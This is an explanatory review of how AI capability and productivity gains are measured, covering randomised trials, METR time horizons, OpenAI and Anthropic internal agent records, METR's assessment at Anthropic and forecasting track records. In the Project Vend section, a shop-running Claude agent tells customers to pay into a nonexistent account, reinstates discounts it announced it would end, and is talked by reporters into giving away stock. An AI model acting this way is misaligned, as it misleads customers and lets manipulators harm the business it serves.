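*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates in which an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course. A drop of that size would move a typical student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Students with the tutor also participated much less in the course's online activities. There were only 30 instructors, so differences between teachers could account for some of the effect, and the estimate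 across all courses (0.29) is weaker evidence. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, contrasts this trial with a study in which a little maths practice with a different AI tutor may have helped struggling middle-school pupils.

*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes the most ambitious design, a Stanford experiment at an Indian IT company. The researchers randomly assigned 6,806 employees to no AI, a weaker Claude model or a choice of models that included stronger ones, and expected about 5,000 to attend. Each participant was to spend a day on the same 14 programming tasks, in an application whose code had never been online. Half of the instructions were precise specifications, and the other half were transcripts of a colleague informally explaining what was needed. The same models were also to attempt every task alone.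 The registry entry, from August, has no results.

This design deals with several of METR's problems. Developers can't hold back tasks, because everyone gets the same ones, and hidden tests grade the code. It should also show directly whether people add anything to what the model can do alone. However, the researchers removed every task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt when given the precise specification. This leaves room for human skill to matter, but it excludes the work on which AI would have saved the most effort.

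### Speed, cost and size

Random assignment is the best way to find out whether a model changed people's results, but it shows this only for the models, people and tasks in the trial. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026. If models' time horizons doubled every 131 days, as METR estimated in January 2026, they grew about 13-fold between those two dates.

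The biology trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to run. Luca Righetti, who helped run it, writes in a February 2026 note for METR that four new frontier models came out during the trial. He thinks finding capable staff is a bigger obstacle than money, since some biology benchmarks cost about as much. He also warns that trials may underestimate models, because participants can be slow to learn how to use them. In this trial, 40% of the participants who had models never uploaded a picture of their work.

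Righetti proposes a large trial about every six months to check the benchmarks that developers run on each new model. This would work only if benchmark scores and uplift rise together, which they hardly did in the medical trial. Testing one model per trial would give two data points a year, too few to tell whether scores and uplift rise together. Testing several models at once would be much more informative, and Righetti notes that adding a model is easy once the participants are in place.

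METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and a return to fixed tasks. Another option is to assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but those unwilling to spend weeks without AI would be even less likely to sign up.

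## Records of agents at work

Experiments on AI-assisted work are slow, and many developers no longer want to take part if it means working without AI. Companies that build models can also study their own staff, who use agents every day in software that records each session. These records contain real and often unclear requests, and a company can analyse them within weeks. However, they don't include a similar group of people doing the same work without agents.

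### OpenAI's researchers

OpenAI published two reports on its researchers' use of agents in 2026, both called *Research acceleration*. According to the September report, OpenAI sorts tasks by how long it estimates a person would need, and an AI classifier searches the records for evidence that the agent succeeded or failed. Sessions with an uncertain outcome don't count.

For its November report, OpenAI updated the method and estimated how often agents succeed without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

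Success varied more with the kind of work than with its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. This 54-point difference is about five times the October difference between the two length bands.

In the September data, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The hours are estimates of how long a person would need, although Fortune (2026) described them as the time agents took. An agent may need far less. An intervention doesn't prove that the agent was stuck, since a researcher may have had a new idea halfway through.

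OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could account for part of the rise since March. In the two-to-four-hour band, for example, if agents completed a constant 70% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones, their overall success rate would still rise from 23% to 46% as routine tasks grew from 22% to 60% of what researchers delegate.

People could instead give better agents harder work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found that the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because a three-hour task can be routine or very difficult.

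The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. The median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. Developers in METR's first trial believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. OpenAI's researchers also complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement.

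In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on shorter tasks only because a person supervises the system. For a team that needs the work done without supervision, the 35% figure is more informative than the announcement.

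### The conflict with time horizons

The best public models have METR time horizons of up to 27 hours, so they should succeed much more often than this on tasks of a few hours. The last column of this table gives the success rates that METR's type of curve predicts for a 27-hour horizon, using the middle of each band. The lower figure assumes a slope of 0.6 and the higher a slope of 0.81, roughly the range for earlier models.

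| Human time | OpenAI, March | OpenAI, October | Predicted from a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 79–86% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 72–78% |

A curve of the same type drawn through OpenAI's two October figures has a slope of 0.66, so success falls with task length about as quickly in OpenAI's records as in METR's tests. But OpenAI's curve reaches 50% success at about 2 hours 13 minutes, and METR's horizon is roughly 12 times as long. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, agents working at OpenAI are about 13 months behind agents in METR's tests.

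Ramez Naam, a writer, reports a much larger gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He sets internal figures from OpenAI and from the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon against each model's METR horizon, which he estimates from its score on the composite index ECI. The estimated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

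Naam also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which makes them about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The curve through OpenAI's October figures gives a similar horizon of about 16 minutes, so Naam's low figure for OpenAI is believable. The same calculation from the ratios gives his estimated METR horizons for the two companies' own models as a little over six hours.

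### How much of the gap is real

Naam lists three objections: the ECI may not be the right measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in his data, and some tasks people delegate may be impossible.

The objection about the ECI is serious. Because horizons grow exponentially, a modest error in converting an index score can produce a large error in hours. If the conversion adds three doublings too many, the true gap is fourfold rather than 33-fold.

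METR's results suggest that Naam's estimates are too high. With the slopes in the table, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of 2.7 to 4.9 hours. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours, apparently also for 80% success, is five to ten times as long. Using METR's measurement reduces the gap with OpenAI from 133-fold to between 13-fold and 24-fold. This range is approximate because the slopes come from older models, but it is close to the 12-fold gap at 50% success.

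The choice of model for comparison explains another part of the larger ratios. Naam's gap for OpenAI falls from 133-fold to 33-fold when he compares OpenAI's agents with the estimated horizon for the same model instead of the best model available. Anthropic's lead could therefore explain much of the 133-fold gap, but not the 33-fold one. No one outside Anthropic knows whether its internal agents do better than OpenAI's, because the company hasn't published comparable figures, an omission Naam reasonably criticises.

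Impossible tasks have a particularly large effect on an 80% horizon. If one in five requests were impossible, even a perfect agent could succeed only 80% of the time. METR checks that its tasks have solutions, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist or implement an idea that can't work. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks in each band were impossible, removing them would raise October's success rates to 54% and 41%. The 80% horizon would then be a little over half an hour, about twice as long but still far below METR's.

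METR and OpenAI may also measure task length differently. METR's times are for newcomers to a project, whereas OpenAI's estimates may be for its own experienced researchers, who might need only a quarter of the time. If so, the gap would shrink by a factor of four. Most of METR's new task times are also estimates.

An agent's work may also have to meet a higher standard in an office than in a test. METR (2025) found that automatic scoring overestimates what an agent can do, and a researcher who has to use the agent's code will notice faults that a test script doesn't check for.

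Naam argues that the gap is growing, and the March and October figures give this some support. The task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed half the time rose from about 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes. That is a doubling every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months. At 80% success, the task length rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. But the 80% comparison is fragile, because both figures lie far below the shortest tasks in the calculation. If October's success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 16 minutes would become 24.

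The gap that remains after these corrections is probably closer to tenfold than to a hundredfold. Much of it comes from the difference between a clear task with a checkable answer and an ordinary request from a colleague.

### Less than full automation

An agent that fails more than half of the time can still save a lot of work. If a researcher spends 15 minutes delegating and checking each three-hour task, and redoes the 54% that the agent fails, she works 1.6 times as fast as she would alone. If delegating and checking took 45 minutes per task, she would work only about 1.3 times as fast.

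Speeding up some tasks doesn't speed up a whole research programme by the same amount. The work that agents do badly takes up a growing share of the remaining time, and experiments still have to wait for computing power. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that agents are automating some components of AI research and development while people remain involved, but that the process has not sped up significantly from end to end.

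According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, which is a looser standard than OpenAI's unaided success. Anthropic also weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so readers can't tell from the 26% and 46% figures which company has automated more of its research.

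### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the whole process of AI research and development instead of separate tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, including results for unreleased models. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens.

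METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, the point on which METR's tests and OpenAI's records differ most.

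METR's estimate is based mainly on the 1.9-fold speedup on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Other reasonable analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

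In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration in progress, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If the rate of progress has doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing what it removed as information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say when a conclusion depended on redacted material. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader with full access might reasonably have reached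 a different estimate.

The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two, and a measurement that could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 can't show whether the company has crossed it. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document made this claim with less certainty, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has crossed it, though she hadn't seen the redacted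 evidence.

### Causes without a comparison group

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, which can show that progress sped up. But many things besides the agents changed over the same period, including staff, computers and research ideas. METR had the data to rule out growth in training compute, but it had no version of Anthropic without agents to compare with, so its 80% is a judgement rather than a measurement.

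OpenAI's records have the same limitation. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the company's main technical help channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours. Agents are the obvious explanation, but better research software would also reduce requests for help. Researchers also run more experiments than ever, but OpenAI acknowledges that its available compute has grown significantly, which could contribute to the increase.

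Counting an agent's output doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic has said that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, in a July 2026 note for METR, argued that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. That estimate depends heavily on the assumptions, because the extra code could be essential or could be something nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Another METR researcher, Amy Deng, used 5,305 records from METR's own staff to look for an upper bound on the gains. An upper bound is a sensible aim because people use agents for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and counting the full time a human would need for those tasks overstates the benefit.

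In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped up discovery. This approach measures finished results, so an agent gets no credit for producing a lot of code that leads to no discovery. Outsiders can use it because it doesn't require access to a company.

But discoveries vary in importance, and a sudden rise may mean that more people are looking. If the number of reported software flaws doubles, for example, the cause could be better tools, more searching or more software. Early counts may also need correcting. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results on 6 October 2026, and The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A count made on the first day would have been three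 too high. Proofs that a computer has checked line by line avoid this problem.

Records are most convincing on questions that don't require a comparison. A single record can prove that an agent can do a task or fail in a particular way, but estimating how often either happens requires knowing about all the attempts. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) describes a report that Gemini 4 did worse in real use than its benchmark scores suggested. Such complaints may well be justified, but unhappy users are more likely to speak up, and nobody counted the satisfied ones.

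A company could create its own comparison by withholding agents from a random sample of tasks. Its researchers might refuse, as some of METR's developers did, and those who say they would give up 40% of their team to keep their agents are unlikely to agree to do tasks without them.

### A shop run by Claude

Anthropic's Project Vend is an open-ended trial with a detailed public record. In spring 2025, the company and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while Andon Labs staff filled the shelves.

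Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to order dangerous items, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It gave Anthropic employees a discount, even though they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

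None of these decisions is difficult on its own. A model that can answer a question about profit margins may still sell at a loss when a friendly customer asks for a favour, and a test of separate questions would miss this. Claudius also received no final grade from which it could learn that it had made a mistake.

The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went much better. Newer Claude models ran the shop with better tools for tracking customers and costs, and Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Claudius could still be naive, however. It was ready to buy onions at a fixed price for later delivery until someone mentioned that US law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958.

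Anthropic thought that the required checks were among the most useful changes and that a second agent acting as chief executive helped much less. That seems plausible, but the models, tools and rules all changed between the two phases, so the results can't show how much each contributed. Running the old model with the new tools would have helped separate their effects.

The shop's results also depended on its customers. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal tried a version of the shop in their newsroom in late 2025 and talked the agent into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation. A profitable month selling to Anthropic's staff was therefore poor evidence of how the shop would do with customers determined to cheat it.

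## How well test results have predicted later models

Many decisions, such as how many accountants a firm should train or what a government should put in a law that will take two years to pass, depend on guesses about what future models will do. Forecasters can use today's results to try to predict the next score on the same test, performance on a different test, or effects in the world, such as revenue and jobs. Enough forecasts from the past two years can now be checked to compare how accurate each kind has been.

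### The next score on the same test

Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them with a few years' experience in AI, answered a survey about the year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of the year. (On RE-Bench, a METR set of seven machine-learning problems, 1 is the level of a human expert.)

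| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts, but the one for FrontierMath was easier than it looks. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%, and people who answered later could base their forecasts on the higher score. On Cybench, which tests hacking, many respondents expected developers not to publish high scores.

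Epoch AI was slightly puzzled that scores on SWE-bench Verified didn't get closer to 90%, since it thought few tasks were faulty. OpenAI's later audit found many more faults, so the forecasters may have judged the models' abilities correctly but underestimated how flawed the test was.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. What they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

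After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, Todd predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, for the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year before then. His forecasts for both tests were higher than most of the panel's.

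Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025, and adding points at the same rate gives about 70% by September 2026. Multiplying the odds of a correct answer at their 2025 rate, about 34-fold a year, instead gives 90%, close to the actual 94%. But starting from o3's 24%, the same method would have given only 55%.

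### Forecasts of the time horizon

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought time horizons might reach eight hours by then. METR had just estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and predicted that horizons would double about every 170 days over the next two years.

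At that rate, 2 hours 17 minutes would have grown to about 16 hours by 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours. That makes Greenblatt look much too cautious. However, GPT-5 had a horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes on METR's January 2026 tasks, and the same growth from that starting point gives 24 hours, which is close to the reported maximum.

At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, those 214 minutes would have grown to about 70 hours. The November tasks are therefore probably not on quite the same scale as the January ones, so comparing horizons from the two sets is a poor way to score a forecast.

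In February 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the doubling time at about 3.5 months. It predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 and that the doubling time would eventually return to seven months. It argued that developers had made quick gains by expanding reinforcement learning from a small share of their computing budgets, and that once reinforcement learning took up a large share, it could grow only as fast as the budgets did.

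METR's November figure shows no sign of the slowdown, although the argument is sensible. The forecast period has another year left, and a slowdown in the last few months would barely change a trend line drawn through many models.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the longest reported time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. By 5 March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. In a new post, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

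The January forecast now looks better than the revision. At METR's latest growth rate, 27 hours in November would become about 35 hours by the end of the year. But Cotra's 100-hour figure referred to tasks like those in METR's older set. Today's models have saturated that set, so nobody can check whether she was right.

### Projecting 27 hours forward

If a horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

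h = h₀ × 2^(t / d)

Here is the result for METR's latest doubling time and for its older trend of seven months:

| Months ahead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 hours | 36 hours | 1.3 |
| 6 | 86 hours | 49 hours | 1.8 |
| 12 | 272 hours | 89 hours | 3.1 |
| 24 | 2,743 hours | 291 hours | 9.4 |

The faster projection reaches nearly seven working weeks after one year and well over a year of work after two. The slower projection reaches just over two working weeks after one year and about seven after two. The ratio between them doubles every 7.4 months.

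The 27-hour starting point is also uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that the choice of tasks often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Including this uncertainty widens the one-year range from 89–272 hours to 44–544 hours. An error in the starting point changes every forecast by the same factor, while the effect of an error in the doubling time compounds as the forecast extends further ahead.

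### What 272 hours would mean for a job

If the faster projection comes true, a model in late 2027 would complete about half of the self-contained, checkable software tasks that take a newcomer nearly seven weeks. If success falls with task length as it did for earlier models, it would complete 80% of those that take 27 to 49 hours. A software company with good automated tests could give models much larger pieces of work than it does now.

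Even if a model reached a seven-week time horizon on software tasks, it might not be able to replace an accountant for seven weeks. Those weeks might consist of 60 separate returns, none of which takes more than a day or two. The hard part is finding out what the clients forgot to mention, and a longer horizon on software tasks is little evidence that a model can do that. METR itself warns that most jobs involve working with other people and have measures of success that no program can score.

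A projection from OpenAI's records of delegated research is more cautious. If the task length at which agents succeed half the time keeps doubling every five months, it will grow from 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026 to about 12 hours a year later. This extrapolates from only two points, but it is more relevant than the 272-hour figure to someone deciding what to delegate.

Very long horizons may also be less informative measures of ability. Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence that if months-long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, an agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work might, with other agents, manage almost any project. A modest gain in ability would then sharply raise its measured horizon. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

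### From simple tests to agents

Agent tests are slow and expensive, so it would be useful to predict their results from cheap question-and-answer benchmarks. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed a method called observational scaling laws. They found that a few underlying abilities explained most of the variation in benchmark scores across dozens of public models. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating those abilities to weaker models' results on agent tests, and used it to predict the results of stronger models, including GPT-4. The predictions were accurate, but the agent tests of the time were much simpler than today's.

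Govind Pimpale and colleagues applied a related method to future models in February 2025. They projected how highly people would rate the next chatbots and converted those ratings into scores on agent tests. For SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026, they predicted 87% for the best agents and 54% for agents whose developers had put little effort into elicitation. The best actual score was 80.9%, which makes theirs a good forecast for a year ahead. Their two predictions were 33 points apart, so a forecaster needs to know how much effort developers will put into elicitation.

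Cotra made a similar prediction in January. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 154 and had been growing by 15.5 points a year, so she predicted 169 for the end of 2026. A model with that score should get about 85% on the original FrontierMath problems, but she expected slightly less, perhaps 80%. If Todd's 94% covers the same problems, her prediction was too low but much closer than his 32%. She had the advantage of knowing the scores at the end of 2025, and FrontierMath is one of the benchmarks in the index, so it is easier to predict from the index than an unrelated test.

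Predictions about everyday tasks went less smoothly. In January, Cotra also listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews them as of 13 August:

| | About 80% likely | About 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Publishable paper in a top journal: arguably done |
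| Playing games | *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old: done | *Slay the Spire 2* like a top player: not done |
| Making games | Passable visual novel: probably done | Excellent text game: not done |
| Video | Coherent four-minute story: close | Film of festival quality: not done |
| Organising | Child's birthday party: unclear | Wedding for 100 guests: not done |

Cotra estimates that the milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Ten tasks is a small sample, and she chose them partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI. She scored them with help from two models, whose answers differed on whether an agent had organised a party. One model's answer was that an agent probably had, but nobody had reported it.

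Several AI systems had perfect scores at the mathematics Olympiad. A single ability score, even one that was accurate on average, would have predicted this result poorly.

Forecasters sometimes underestimate how much a test result predicts. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, such as FrontierMath's, and coming up with new ideas, but the gap turned out to be small in mathematics.

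### Effects in the world

The people who forecast 2025's benchmark scores well did badly on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Applying the same growth to the correct figure would have given a forecast of about $22 billion, which is still far too low.

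By contrast, they overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, but the figure was about 0.6%.

Later revenue forecasts were also too low. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

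Cotra had a similar record for 2025. She overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and underestimated revenue, predicting only $17 billion. Her errors run against the common claim that AI improves faster on tests than in usefulness. Revenue isn't the same as usefulness, since customers may pay for tools that disappoint them, but such growth is hard to explain if the tools did little for anyone.

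### Why forecasts miss

Saturation makes progress look slower than it is, as it probably did on SWE-bench Verified. Progress can then look faster than it is when testers replace a saturated benchmark, because the new one may detect gains that the old one missed.

Forecasters have found it harder to allow for changes in training. Cotra registered her FrontierMath forecast about a week before OpenAI announced o3, which had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. Scores jumped from 2% to 24%, and earlier results had given no sign of this. Greenblatt then made the opposite mistake by expecting further big jumps from the same method in 2025. Todd says he often forecast progress halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since, but models stayed on the faster one.

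Better elicitation can raise a score without a new model. GPT-5's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose when testers loosened the limits on cost and turns, so anyone forecasting scores on that test would have needed to predict those limits as well as the models' ability.

Finally, developers train for the tests that matter to them. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. This makes the next score easier to forecast, since scores on a benchmark that appears in every product announcement will probably keep rising. But it also makes the score a worse guide to other abilities, because developers have not put the same effort into other tasks, such as organising a party.

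### The cases for and against extrapolation

The best argument for extrapolating is that time horizons have grown for years, and on more than one test. METR compared several curves on models from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth has since sped up. *WeirdML Time Horizons* finds a doubling time of 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8) on a different set of machine-learning tasks. Its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is about 38 hours, three times METR's, so the two tests' growth rates are much closer than their horizon estimates.

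Cotra argues that growth could become faster still, because AI now speeds up the research that improves it. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. Suppose overall progress becomes s times as fast while computing power grows at its old rate, and let r be the old contribution of computing power divided by that of better methods. Researchers must then improve their methods

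m = s + (s − 1) × r

times as fast as before. For a doubling of overall progress, with r between 0.5 and 1, m is 2.5 to 3. Better methods also require experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so AI must multiply the researchers' labour by m², or about 6 to 9. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 because the easy ideas run out faster too. If this effect compounds, she writes, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

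That conclusion depends on numbers that nobody knows well. The overall speedup at Anthropic could be 1.3 or 3 rather than 2. With r equal to 1, a speedup of 1.3 implies that AI multiplies labour by 2.6, and a speedup of 3 implies that it does so by 25. Anthropic's staff report a factor of about 12, but METR's first trial with developers found that people's own estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable.

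One argument against extrapolating is that the data can't show where growth will stop. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off because it has seen no slowdown. Without a slowdown, tiny differences in the data would put the curve's ceiling in very different places. This is a good reason to prefer an exponential for now, but in 2026 an exponential may look identical to a curve that levels off in 2028.

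The stronger argument is that test trends have been a poor guide to delegated work. One good example is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. According to Todd, events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. But Naam calculates that its task lengths, at 80% success, are more than 100 times those OpenAI and Google have reported from inside their companies.

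Even if Naam's ratio is several times too high, the difference is still far larger than the errors in the doubling time. Extrapolating for another six months to a year is reasonable for well-specified coding and mathematics, where forecasters have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it. For the work people actually give agents, the agents' current success rate is a better starting point.
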